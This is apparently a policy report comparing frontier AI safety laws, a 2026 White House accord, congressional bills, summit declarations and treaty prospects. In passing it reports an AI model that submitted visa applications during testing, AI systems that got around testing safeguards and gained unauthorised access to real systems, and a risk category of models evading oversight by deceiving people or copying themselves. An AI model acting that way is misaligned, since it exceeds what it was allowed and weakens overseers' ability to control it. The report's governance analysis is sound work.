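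New York's amended act has the same computing and revenue limits as SB 53 and the same central duty to publish a framework and comply with it. Its incident rule is stricter, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it happened. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who must register their ownership with the office and pay for its work. The office can also write further rules. California has no equivalent specialist regulator, so New York delegates more power.

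Legislators in both states therefore voted to ban the release of models that were too dangerous, but each state's governor kept the ban out of the final law. Neither law includes the companies' Seoul promise to stop. The promise can still become enforceable if a company writes it into the framework the law requires, but neither state makes companies include it. Illinois lawmakers passed a third frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

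### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act is about supporting the AI industry, labelling AI-generated content and regulating "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical devices. Under Article 32, operators of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

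The article applies only to models above a computing threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations. A model must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks with a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Because all three conditions must be met, the ministry can decide that a model above the threshold is not covered. The ministry reported at the start that it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that qualified.

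| | California | New York, as amended | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the ministry |
| Public information on testing | Summary of results at release | Similar | None required by Article 32 |
| Who can act | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new oversight office | Science ministry |
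| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

If a Korean developer neglects its risk assessment, the ministry must first investigate and order it to fix the problem. The ministry can impose a fine only if the developer ignores the order, and it has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, so the ministry has someone to deal with if one of their models ever qualifies.

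South Korea was debating an AI law well before it hosted the May 2024 summit. A parliamentary subcommittee had approved a bill in February 2023, but it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended, about a week after the summit. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the current act. The summit could have influenced the safety provisions written afterwards, but it cannot explain why South Korea wanted a law.

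Hosting the summit seems to have influenced South Korea's safety institute more than the duties of its AI developers. The country's president announced at the summit that it would set up the institute, which opened in November and has a legal basis in Article 12 of the act. The act's duty for large models looks less like the Seoul text. Article 32 does not require companies to set risk thresholds, publish a framework or stop if safeguards fail, although the Korean companies Naver and Samsung had promised all three. The article's test of cumulative computing power is closer to the EU's AI Act, which was already law.

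### The White House commitments and Biden's order

The White House commitments of July 2023 included a promise of internal and external red-teaming before release. That October, President Biden's executive order turned part of the promise into a legal duty for the largest developers.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training models above the 10^26 threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in red-team tests. They had already promised to run most of these tests. The order did not set a minimum amount of testing or require companies to release only safe models.

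Some direct evidence links the order to the companies' voluntary commitments. In its section on foreign policy, Biden mentioned the commitments and told officials to encourage allies to support similar ones. The reporting duty does not cite them, but it covers the same red-teaming, and the White House produced both texts within four months of each other.

The Commerce Department began demanding reports in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that September, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The testing promise became binding at the federal level within months and lapsed about a year later. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it just as easily. A statute like California's is harder to pass or repeal.

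### The "morally binding" accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The other four represented Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text, which the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length, has four layers:

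1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
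4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and oversees the response.

The accord is closer to financial auditing than to the testing that companies promised in 2023 and in Seoul. An auditor can find that a company's monitoring works as designed without testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The third layer allows an "evaluator", who might test the model, but the evaluator's job is still to assess the controls. The published layers contain no risk threshold and no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

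Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who took part in the meeting, called the commitments voluntary. The White House announced no way to enforce them. But according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The accord could therefore lead to a law or delay one. Zuckerberg described it as a start, but Trump had promised earlier the same day not to support calls for "guardrails" on AI.

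The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the force's first action to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. Congress has passed no law requiring such reports, but the companies may well comply anyway, given how the administration has treated them when it disliked a release.

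At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed to dates for some of their promises. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

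These dates make the accord more precise, since anyone will be able to check whether a company has announced an auditor by 31 December, but they leave the audit itself as vague as before. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December for work to begin in the summer has met the requirement. The minimum standards are internal, so one company's could be well below another's.

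### Who counts as independent?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls it now judges, or agree on a scope that excludes the main dangers, and still truthfully report that an independent auditor had found its controls in order. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and outside review of the auditors' work.

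Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals. Both firms would gain from rules that favour established auditors. Still, the gap is real, since the accord calls for "independent" auditors and board committees without defining the word for either. Financial auditing has had to deal with the same problem, because companies pay their own auditors.

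In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) is more favourable. He calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. The argument for the accord is that companies can begin at once, while a statute takes years and may be out of date by the time it passes. But NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. If so, the accord mainly adds shared deadlines and the involvement of company boards.

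### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is using an older law to ask some of the questions that the accord leaves to auditors. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The inquiry had begun that summer, before the accord, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October. The agency told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

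The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so ignoring the accord could be riskier than it looks. A company that tells customers it has an independent auditor is making a factual claim, and the agency could investigate if the auditor had designed the controls. There is no public sign that the FTC is investigating a broken promise to test a model. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

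### The bills in Congress

Federal bills have borrowed more openly from the states than from any international text. In June 2026 a frontier developer published a policy blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that under this plan Congress would copy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill into federal law and then override the states.

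The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the suspension could cover all three frontier laws. The draft would have replaced several sets of state duties with one federal set, and states could no longer have required more of companies.

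In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have had to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they released it, as in California, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, matching New York instead of California. The government would also license "independent verification organizations" to examine the largest developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that Congress's auditors would report every year on whether these organizations had stayed independent of the companies.

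The bill made little progress in that form. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set safety standards, to require independent audits and to leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. None of them would override stronger state laws.

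| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Revised bill, without Obernolte's formal support | Introduced | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
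| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on testing, because it covers models before a company's own staff use them as well as before the public does. In Seoul, the companies left open whether internal use counted as deployment. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The MONITOR Act would change current practice less than it might seem. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's interventions since April already amount to a licensing regime, even though the June executive order disclaims one. A statute would at least give companies published rules and a way to challenge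 a refusal.

The think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, considers both government testing and private verifiers workable. Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for their fees, which removes one of Desai's worries, but the government has to find enough of them. Private verifiers can expand faster, but they would need the licensing and supervision that the White House accord lacks.

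Several developers now want binding rules. Amodei wrote at the end of November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small firms cannot. The state laws partly address this concern by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, even if their models are dangerous.

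Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto whatever they pass, and according to Duball he still opposes federal AI legislation.

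## Which declarations were ignored, and why?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments planned to propose shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, but they do not appear to have done so. The next two summits, in Paris and New Delhi, ended in statements with no promise to test frontier models. Britain and Canada each planned a law on advanced AI, but neither passed it.

### The Seoul thresholds

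In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit in February 2025.

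China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made the plan to define these thresholds sound firmer than it was by announcing that nations had "signed up to developing proposals".

The OECD held a preparatory public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. But the Paris statement contains no thresholds, and governments still have no common ones.

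Companies did better at meeting the same deadline for the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Each company could write its own framework, and anyone could see which ones had published nothing. The ministers, however, had to agree with one another, and their statement assigned no one to write a first draft. The politics also changed. Britain elected a new government in July 2024, Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and France wanted that summit to focus more on opportunity than risk.

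The ministers had also looked forward to the final version of the scientific report on AI safety before Paris, and Yoshua Bengio's team published it a week before the summit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The report already had a chair and a team of authors, and governments did not have to agree on a threshold. The ministers also planned to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing, and the network of AI safety institutes has done some of that work through joint exercises.

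### The Paris statement of 2025

About 100 people from 30 countries attended the Bletchley summit. Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which CSIS thinks made consensus much harder. In the Paris statement, governments included "safe" in a list of qualities that AI should have and noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, but added nothing on frontier models. Their more concrete plans were for a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

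EU governments approved the Paris summit statement as a non-binding instrument four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). US Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", but his speech came too late to explain why the statement contains so little about safety.

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the declaration. The United Kingdom and the United States, which had set up the first AI safety institutes, did not. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette reported, and the two countries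 apparently had opposing motives. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal as a way to keep working closely with American partners. The official British explanation also looks weaker because Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, which does not mention national security.

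The statement contains no promise to test, so two more signatures would have done little for testing. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign because it found the statement too vague, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes the Paris summit as part of a wider turn towards innovation and national competition. That year the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity". Shamir and Khullar suggest that AI's rapid progress may have led governments to abandon joint safety efforts to secure its economic benefits. The change of president is a simpler explanation for the shift in the United States.

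### The New Delhi Declaration

The AI Impact Summit (2026) produced its declaration in February 2026, and it has the most signatures of any summit text. Malay Mail (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations when India released it, and the list on the Indian foreign ministry's website has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune (2026) noted that the United States and China had endorsed it. Russia and Ukraine are also on the list, as are Israel and Iran.

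The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "testing", "safety" or "risk". The signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices. The benchmarks, which are optional, are the closest the text comes to testing.

On 10 February, the week before the summit, EU governments received a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its security section is identical to the final one, so negotiators did not remove a testing promise after that date, though an earlier draft may have contained one. Because the final text makes no promise on testing, it would be inaccurate to say that governments ignored it on that point.

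### The British and Canadian bills

Before the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, there is no such law. In October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

Ministers have not ruled out all legislation. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI systems that evade human control, and would look at how to report near misses. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that, days later, the government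 proposed adding a clause to the bill giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could gain the power to test models without requiring developers to do so.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include the lack of statutory powers to access models, to require safety evidence before release and to stop a model.

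The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He feared that if Britain regulated, it would lose "access to the frontier models". Officials reportedly also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

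The fear is reasonable for a medium-sized market with no leading developer of its own. But the institute lost access for 17 days in September, when Britain had no such law, so keeping testing voluntary did not protect that access. The EU has made testing compulsory and kept most of the large American developers, although its market is much bigger. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

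Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. The government had introduced the bill in June 2022, before ChatGPT and all of the AI summits, so the summit declarations cannot explain why it wanted a law. The bill would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce risks, but it left much of the detail to later regulations. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models, and a parliamentary committee was still studying the bill when it died. Any successor would have to start from the beginning. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister in May 2025, soon said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

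### Floridi's explanation

Floridi thinks the number of declarations is part of the problem, which he calls normative inflation. If a central bank prints money faster than the economy grows, each note buys less. In his view, each new declaration likewise influences behaviour less if governments never build the means to enforce any of them. Researchers had counted 84 documents with AI ethics principles by 2019, and many more have appeared since.

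He compares this to Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, except that the wolf is real every time. People stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on the warning. Companies lose nothing by joining a declaration and would look bad if they refused, so they sign and change very little.

Floridi argues that this does active harm. Campaigners use up limited time and political capital on drafting principles, and politicians can answer demands for a law by pointing to work already under way. Institutions may produce too many texts because each wants to look relevant, but he thinks powerful companies and states also encourage the confusion because weak rules suit them.

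He accepts iterative soft law, which leads towards binding rules, and objects to the substitutive kind. He offers four signs that a text is iterative:

- a sunset clause or a review mechanism
- a stated path to a binding text, with a timetable
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors
- monitoring or reporting, however minimal.

He writes that a text with none of these signs is "almost certainly substitutive", but that even having all four may not save a text if political will collapses. The table applies his signs to the main summit texts and, for comparison, to the OECD principles and the G7's Hiroshima code.

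| Text | Review | Path to a binding text | Named actors | Monitoring | Floridi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Yes | No | Partly; an OECD committee follows progress | Yes | Arguably iterative |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Yes | Partly; expects later regulation but sets no date | Partly; developers as a group | Yes, since 2025 | None given |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No, only a plan to meet again | No | No | No | Substitutive |
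| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Partly; proposals due before the next summit | No | No | No | Substitutive |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No, only a list of later meetings | No | None for safety | None for safety | Substitutive |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Substitutive |

The table is mostly consistent with Floridi's account, which exempts only the OECD principles because the OECD already had a system of peer review and because, he writes, the EU AI Act's legislative history refers to them. The second reason depends on later events, so a drafter could not have used it in 2019.

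Some of his details are open to challenge. He credits the Seoul ministerial statement with securing the companies' commitments, but those are in a separate text, which did specify who had to act and by when. He also writes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics creates no monitoring mechanism, although it has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation.

A larger problem is that Floridi calls the four signs necessary, yet he accepts the OECD principles as arguably iterative even though they have no timetable for a binding text. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines had no timetable for a treaty either, and Australia still based its Privacy Act on them. The signs also don't predict which text had more influence on law. The Hiroshima code meets them at least as well as the OECD principles do, but it contributed only some wording to the preamble of the EU AI Act, while the OECD's definition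 of AI entered several laws.

Canada offers a clearer case of a text that had a stated path to binding law and still failed to become binding. In September 2023 its government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which included adversarial testing. The code was meant to apply until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, already before Parliament as a bill, took effect. This failure fits Floridi's warning about political will.

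### Did the declarations make binding rules more likely?

Floridi says he would be proved wrong if evidence showed that successive declarations had made "binding follow-on agreements" more likely. If "agreements" means treaties, the evidence so far does not refute him. None of the summits has led to a treaty on testing frontier models. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but work on it began years before the Bletchley summit.

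The evidence is more mixed if national and European laws count too. Binding rules for frontier developers multiplied after 2023, but most of them came from plans that predated the Seoul summit. The best evidence against Floridi is that the Seoul company commitments probably helped make safety frameworks common before California required them, and probably influenced the EU code's wording on thresholds. These declarations may have made rules slightly easier to write, but nobody has shown that the laws would have failed without them.

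His opposite claim, that more declarations make binding rules less likely, is not proven either. Reynolds's argument against a British law was about access to models, and Canada's bill ran out of time. There is no good evidence that a declaration took the law's place in either case. Japan is a more plausible example, because the Hiroshima code may have made a stricter law seem unnecessary there, but that link is speculative too.

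Floridi's theory predicts that later declarations will matter less than earlier ones, and so far they have. Bletchley and Seoul led to a network of testing institutes and a set of company frameworks, while Paris and New Delhi had no visible effect on testing. But the later texts also contained much weaker requests, so their lack of influence may have nothing to do with fatigue. The declarations of September and November 2026 should provide better evidence, because their signatories returned to testing after three years of summits.

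A declaration can fail as law and still influence what people argue about. Floridi accepts that a first declaration on a subject can set an agenda and help form a consensus. For example, the EU code's list of risks drew partly on the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. In 2025, British parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking a promise because the company had signed one in Seoul. Floridi calls this kind of leverage real but "not equivalent to governance", and the parliamentarians' criticism did not force Google to change anything.

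A summit's agenda can also work against testing. France used its summit to announce more than €109 billion in AI investment. CSIS found that none of the companies that had met their Seoul commitments presented their safety frameworks there; they showed new products instead.

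## Are states moving towards a treaty on frontier model testing?

The signatories of the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration want common standards for testing frontier models, but they did not promise to negotiate a treaty, and neither the United States nor China is among them. The only AI treaty so far, from the Council of Europe, contains no specific duty to test frontier models.

### The Council of Europe convention

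The Council of Europe has 46 members, including every EU country, Britain, Türkiye and Ukraine. They negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence between 2022 and 2024 with the EU and 11 non-member countries, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part. The Council's ministers adopted the text in May 2024.

The United States and some other negotiators wanted the convention to deal mainly with public authorities, while the EU wanted it to cover private companies as well. Under the compromise, a government that joins must apply the convention to its own use of AI and to companies acting on its behalf. For other companies, it only has to "address" the risks, and it declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's rules to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures".

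A country with a frontier developer could choose the second option, issue voluntary guidelines, and argue that it had met its treaty obligation, even though the developer would have no new legal duty.

The convention also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which is the stage when pre-deployment testing happens. Countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

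Governments that join the convention must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention requires testing before first use only "where appropriate", and each government decides when that is. It has no computing threshold and no list of dangerous capabilities. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, it is high on obligation but low on precision. It is also fairly low on delegation, because governments report to a conference of the parties that cannot fine them or overrule their interpretation.

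The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It was still not in force in March 2026, a year and a half after it opened for signature. The United States signed it under President Biden, but a signature alone does not bind it.

Framework conventions can lead to more specific protocols, as the ozone treaty did. A protocol on frontier testing would have to include the United States and China to cover most of the leading developers, and neither seems likely to join one through the Council of Europe.

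### From Evian to Paris

Governments used five other forums or texts in 2026 to discuss international rules for frontier AI:

| Step | Participants | Notable absences | Follow-up promised | Follow-up by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit in Evian, June | G7 leaders | China, which is not a member | Closer cooperation on AI | Digital ministers met in October and listed a high-level group as one option |
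| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission on the launch list | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | Common standards and incident reporting; exploring an institution | More countries joined; the Paris signatories cited it |
| UN Security Council meeting, 23 September | A body in which the US and China both hold permanent seats | Most UN members have no seat | No specific promise that the Paris signatories cited | The Paris signatories cited the meeting |
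| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | US, China, Germany, India; Google and Meta | A common evaluation framework, published findings and a shared repository | New signatories within a day; no dates for the rest |
| Britain's G20 plan, 30 November | No signatories yet | Not applicable | Draft standards before the Miami summit in December; a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 | Standards not yet due |

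In Evian, the G7 leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. On 17 June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set international rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

#### The Call for Control and the Security Council

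*Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the Call for Control. The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, so the initiative was not just European. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the launch list.

The signatories pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland contains requests to companies, governments and UN members. The request to UN members is the closest any of these texts comes to a treaty. The signatories ask them to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".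 The request sets no deadline and names no country to lead the work.

The Security Council discussed AI two days later. Unlike states that sign a declaration, the Council can bind all UN members without a new treaty. In 2004 it used this power to require every state to pass laws against private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The Council could in theory require states to make their developers test frontier models, but either the United States or China could veto such a resolution.

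#### The Paris Declaration

President Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, in person or by video. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among them, although the United States did not sign.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The list that the Dutch government published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It omits the civil society groups and one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

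The wording also differs between copies. In the Canadian copy, signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch and Élysée copies add "verification", which any testing treaty would need, but the signatories did not explain who would verify what.

The governments that backed the Call for Control and those that signed in Paris have not yet become a single coalition. Only five of the nine Paris signatories were on the Call's launch list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. France, Japan and Britain signed in Paris but were not on the launch list. Germany, Singapore and Spain had backed the Call but are not on the Paris list.

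The Paris signatories named five earlier efforts as groundwork:

- the G7's Hiroshima process
- the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul
- the G7 meeting on AI in Evian
- the Security Council meeting of 23 September
- the Call for Control.

None of the five is a binding rule on testing. The list leaves out the EU's AI Act, which already applies in Finland, France and the Netherlands. It also leaves out the Council of Europe convention, although Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway have signed it. References to binding law might have put off some companies, but there is no public drafting record to show whether that is why they were left out.

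The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test protocols and benchmarking tools. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised that legal frameworks should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but set no date for any of these promises.

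The Paris text is more cautious than the Call about creating a new institution. The Paris signatories saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information on serious incidents, but they did not mention an organisation that could set standards or verify compliance.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency. He wanted common principles and standards that would secure the necessary transparency and access, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

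The plan became more specific on 30 November, when Burnham proposed four guardrails to a parliamentary committee. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
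4. AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail is the most relevant to testing. Burnham went further when he spoke to the committee, suggesting that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The government's written summary leaves out this suggestion. Embedding evaluators in a company would be a much larger concession than ordinary testing before release, because they could see models during training and internal use, before the company prepares them for release.

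The AI Security Institute warned in a letter dated 29 November that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham then asked the institute to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and offered its expertise to other countries.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. Brown brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and Burnham hopes to do something similar for AI, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. In 2009 the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules but is not based on a treaty. Its recommendations become binding only when countries write them into their own law. Even if Burnham matched Brown's success,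 the result might still be soft law, but with a permanent body to monitor it.

Burnham does not have a crisis like the one Brown faced when he hosted the G20 in 2009, after banks had failed and every large economy was in trouble. Chatham House (2026) recommended preparing for an AI crisis with diplomatic back-channels, like the "red phones" of the Cold War, and better information-sharing between companies and governments. Governments could set these up without agreeing on a test, which makes them a more modest goal than a treaty.

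Britain has also decided to seek an international agreement before it passes its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Opponents of an agreement could therefore delay the British law too. The EU did not wait, and other countries can now copy its working set of duties.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

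Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can require tests. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so the panel can describe evidence that a capability is dangerous but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The Dialogue produces a summary written by its chairs, not a negotiated agreement.

The two bodies could still help treaty negotiators. Countries with no testing institute would have evidence that does not come from the American or Chinese government or the companies. The panel might also help governments agree on which capabilities matter, as the scientific report from Bletchley did for the drafters of the EU code. But the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. An American government might therefore not accept the panel's findings as a neutral basis for talks.

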